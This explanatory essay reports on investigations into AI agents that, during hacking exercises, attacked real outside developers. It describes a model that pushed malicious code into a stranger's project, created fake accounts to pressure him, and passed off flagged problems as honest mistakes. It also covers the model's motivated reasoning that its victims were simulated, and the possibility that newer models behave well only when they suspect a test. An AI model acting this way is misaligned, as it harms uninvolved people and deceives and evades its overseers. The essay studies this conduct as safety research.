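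In the worst of these runs, the model tried to get malicious code into software whose developer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted the code and created fake accounts to pressure the developer to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when people pointed out problems with the code, the model called them an honest mistake, appeared to correct them, and tried to put the malicious code back. The developer never accepted the code, and the institute found no actual harm.

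"It wanted the flag" explains much of the model's behavior. XenoSpectrum reports that the model tried permitted methods before it turned to the developer's software. It would have had no reason to try those methods first if its aim had been to harm the developer. Wanting the flag also explains why it changed tactics when something got in its way, but not why it was willing to attack a stranger.

One possible explanation is that the model thought the developer wasn't real. It had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the institute had invented them for the exercise. On this explanation its goal was harmless and only its belief was wrong. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

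### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on behalf of the institute. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.

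They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 replays for each number of clarifications. In separate trials, they asked the model directly about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5's answers changed, and it usually said that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person. But the rate of attacks stayed the same, and with all 16 clarifications it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. This rules out a large effect of the clarifications on the attacks but not a small one, because a model that stopped one time in ten would still attack in all 25 replays about 7% of the time.

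If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the developer wasn't real, it should have attacked less often when it thought he was real. This test is like removing one of the woman's two reasons for carrying an umbrella. On the face of it, the explanation failed. Experiments can therefore count against explanations based on a model's beliefs, so these explanations are more than stories that could be told about any behaviour.

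Such attributions can also pass experimental tests. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on similar incidents in its own tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This gives some experimental support to the claim that it attacked because it thought it was allowed to.

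Mythos 5 did respond to one change, a section that Järviniemi and colleagues added to the summary saying that the developer was real and out of bounds, and that the model must not attack. It then attacked in 3 of 25 replays, down from 25 of 25, though they find it concerning that the model ever ignored the instruction. The 16 clarifications had already said that the developer was out of bounds, so the direct order not to attack probably made the difference, rather than the information about who would be hurt.

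### Being told and believing

The explanation is about what Mythos 5 believed, and changing what it had read in the replays may not have changed its beliefs. A person can read that a stock is worthless and keep buying it because they don't believe what they read. There are several reasons to doubt that the model believed the clarifications.

The edited summary described the developer as off limits but still listed the attack on him among the next things to do. According to the summary, the attack also wouldn't lead to the flag. A model that wanted the flag and believed this should have stopped even if it cared nothing about the developer. So if the model believed whatever it was told, the replays would count against "it wanted the flag" as well as against "it thought he wasn't real".

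The model's answers also changed as the attack went on. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after each turn of the replays that contained all 16 clarifications, it answered increasingly often that the developer was simulated and that attacking him would help with its task. Little of what Mythos 5 had learned along the way supported this change. Another model reviewed the new evidence and judged that it pointed against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and towards a link in only one.

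On Dennett's account, neither the answers nor the attacks show by themselves what the model believed. An observer has to ask which attribution best predicts both:

- "It knows that he is real and doesn't care" fits the early answers and the attacks, but not the later claims that he was simulated.
- "It thinks that he is simulated" fits the attacks and the later claims, but not the early answers.
- "It accepts whatever lets it get on with the task" fits the attacks and the change in its answers. It also predicts that the model will reason badly in one particular direction.

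Järviniemi and colleagues favour something like the last of these, which they call "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence of simulation a file showing that the developer's project used an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use one. It also argued that an exercise must have a solution, so this must be it. Every bad argument that the investigators found favoured the view that the developer was simulated, whereas a merely careless reasoner would probably also make mistakes that favoured the opposite view.

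The leaning is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer was in fact real, and a poor argument for a true conclusion is easy to overlook. Anthropic made a better comparison when it studied another incident involving Mythos 5. It showed separate copies of the model the results of each action in isolation, without the record of what had gone before. The copies were much more likely than the original to take these results as signs of a real system. They had the same network and no attack to defend. (They also hadn't read the task's instructions, which wrongly said that there was no internet access, so motive may not be the whole difference.)

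In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. In that other incident too, clearer evidence that the surroundings were real had little effect on the attack, and Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So its beliefs about what was real may have affected its behavior after all, but only once it could no longer explain the evidence away.

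A better test would look for the belief that the developer is a real person in a task that doesn't involve the attack. Investigators could give the model the same clarifications and then ask it to decide, for example, whether to publish his home address. If it treated him as a real person there and still attacked him in the replays, ignorance would be a poor explanation of the attack. If it treated him as a fictional character in both, it probably never took in the clarifications.

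### Why newer models attacked less

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. To find out how common the problem was, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

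| Anthropic's models | Runs | OpenAI's models | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it had. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

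This may be because the newer models are less willing to attack outsiders, whoever is watching, or because they are just as willing but recognise the test and behave well during it. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, since adding more alignment exercises reduced a model's biased reasoning on a test that wasn't used in training. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

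Suppose that suspicion always prevents an attack, and that a newer model with no suspicions would attack as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60% of runs. Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs, so it could have been unsuspecting in only 1 run in 60. For Mythos 5.1, the figure is 1 run in 200. The second reading can therefore fully explain the low attack rates only if these models suspected a test in nearly every run, whether or not they mentioned it in their written reasoning. A mixture of the two readings could explain the rates without that assumption.

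To find out whether a model attacks less often because it suspects a test, researchers could change the suspicion and leave the rest alone, either by making the exercise more realistic or by altering the model's internal activity, as researchers did with the Othello network. If attacks remained rare once the suspicion had gone, the model would really be less willing to attack, whereas a return of attacks would show that its good behaviour had depended on being watched. This is a fairer experiment than comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, because the model may be more suspicious in the runs where an attack would be most blatant, and it may have suspicions that it doesn't write down. Telling the model that nobody is testing it wouldn't help, because it might not believe that.

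Suspecting an alignment test is also different from thinking that nothing is real. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it attacked more often than any other model except Mythos 5. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that it attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model may attack more freely than it would in the real world if it thinks its victims are imaginary, but may hold back if it thinks its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such attacks seriously anyway, because Mythos 5 also said that its target was simulated when it was attacking a real person.

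A low attack rate doesn't always mean restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its stated reason for stopping was mostly a practical obstacle. Opus 5's stated reason was mostly that going further would be harmful or outside the task. To predict what either model will do when an attack is easy, an observer needs to know which of these reasons it was actually acting on, and would have to remove the obstacles to find out.
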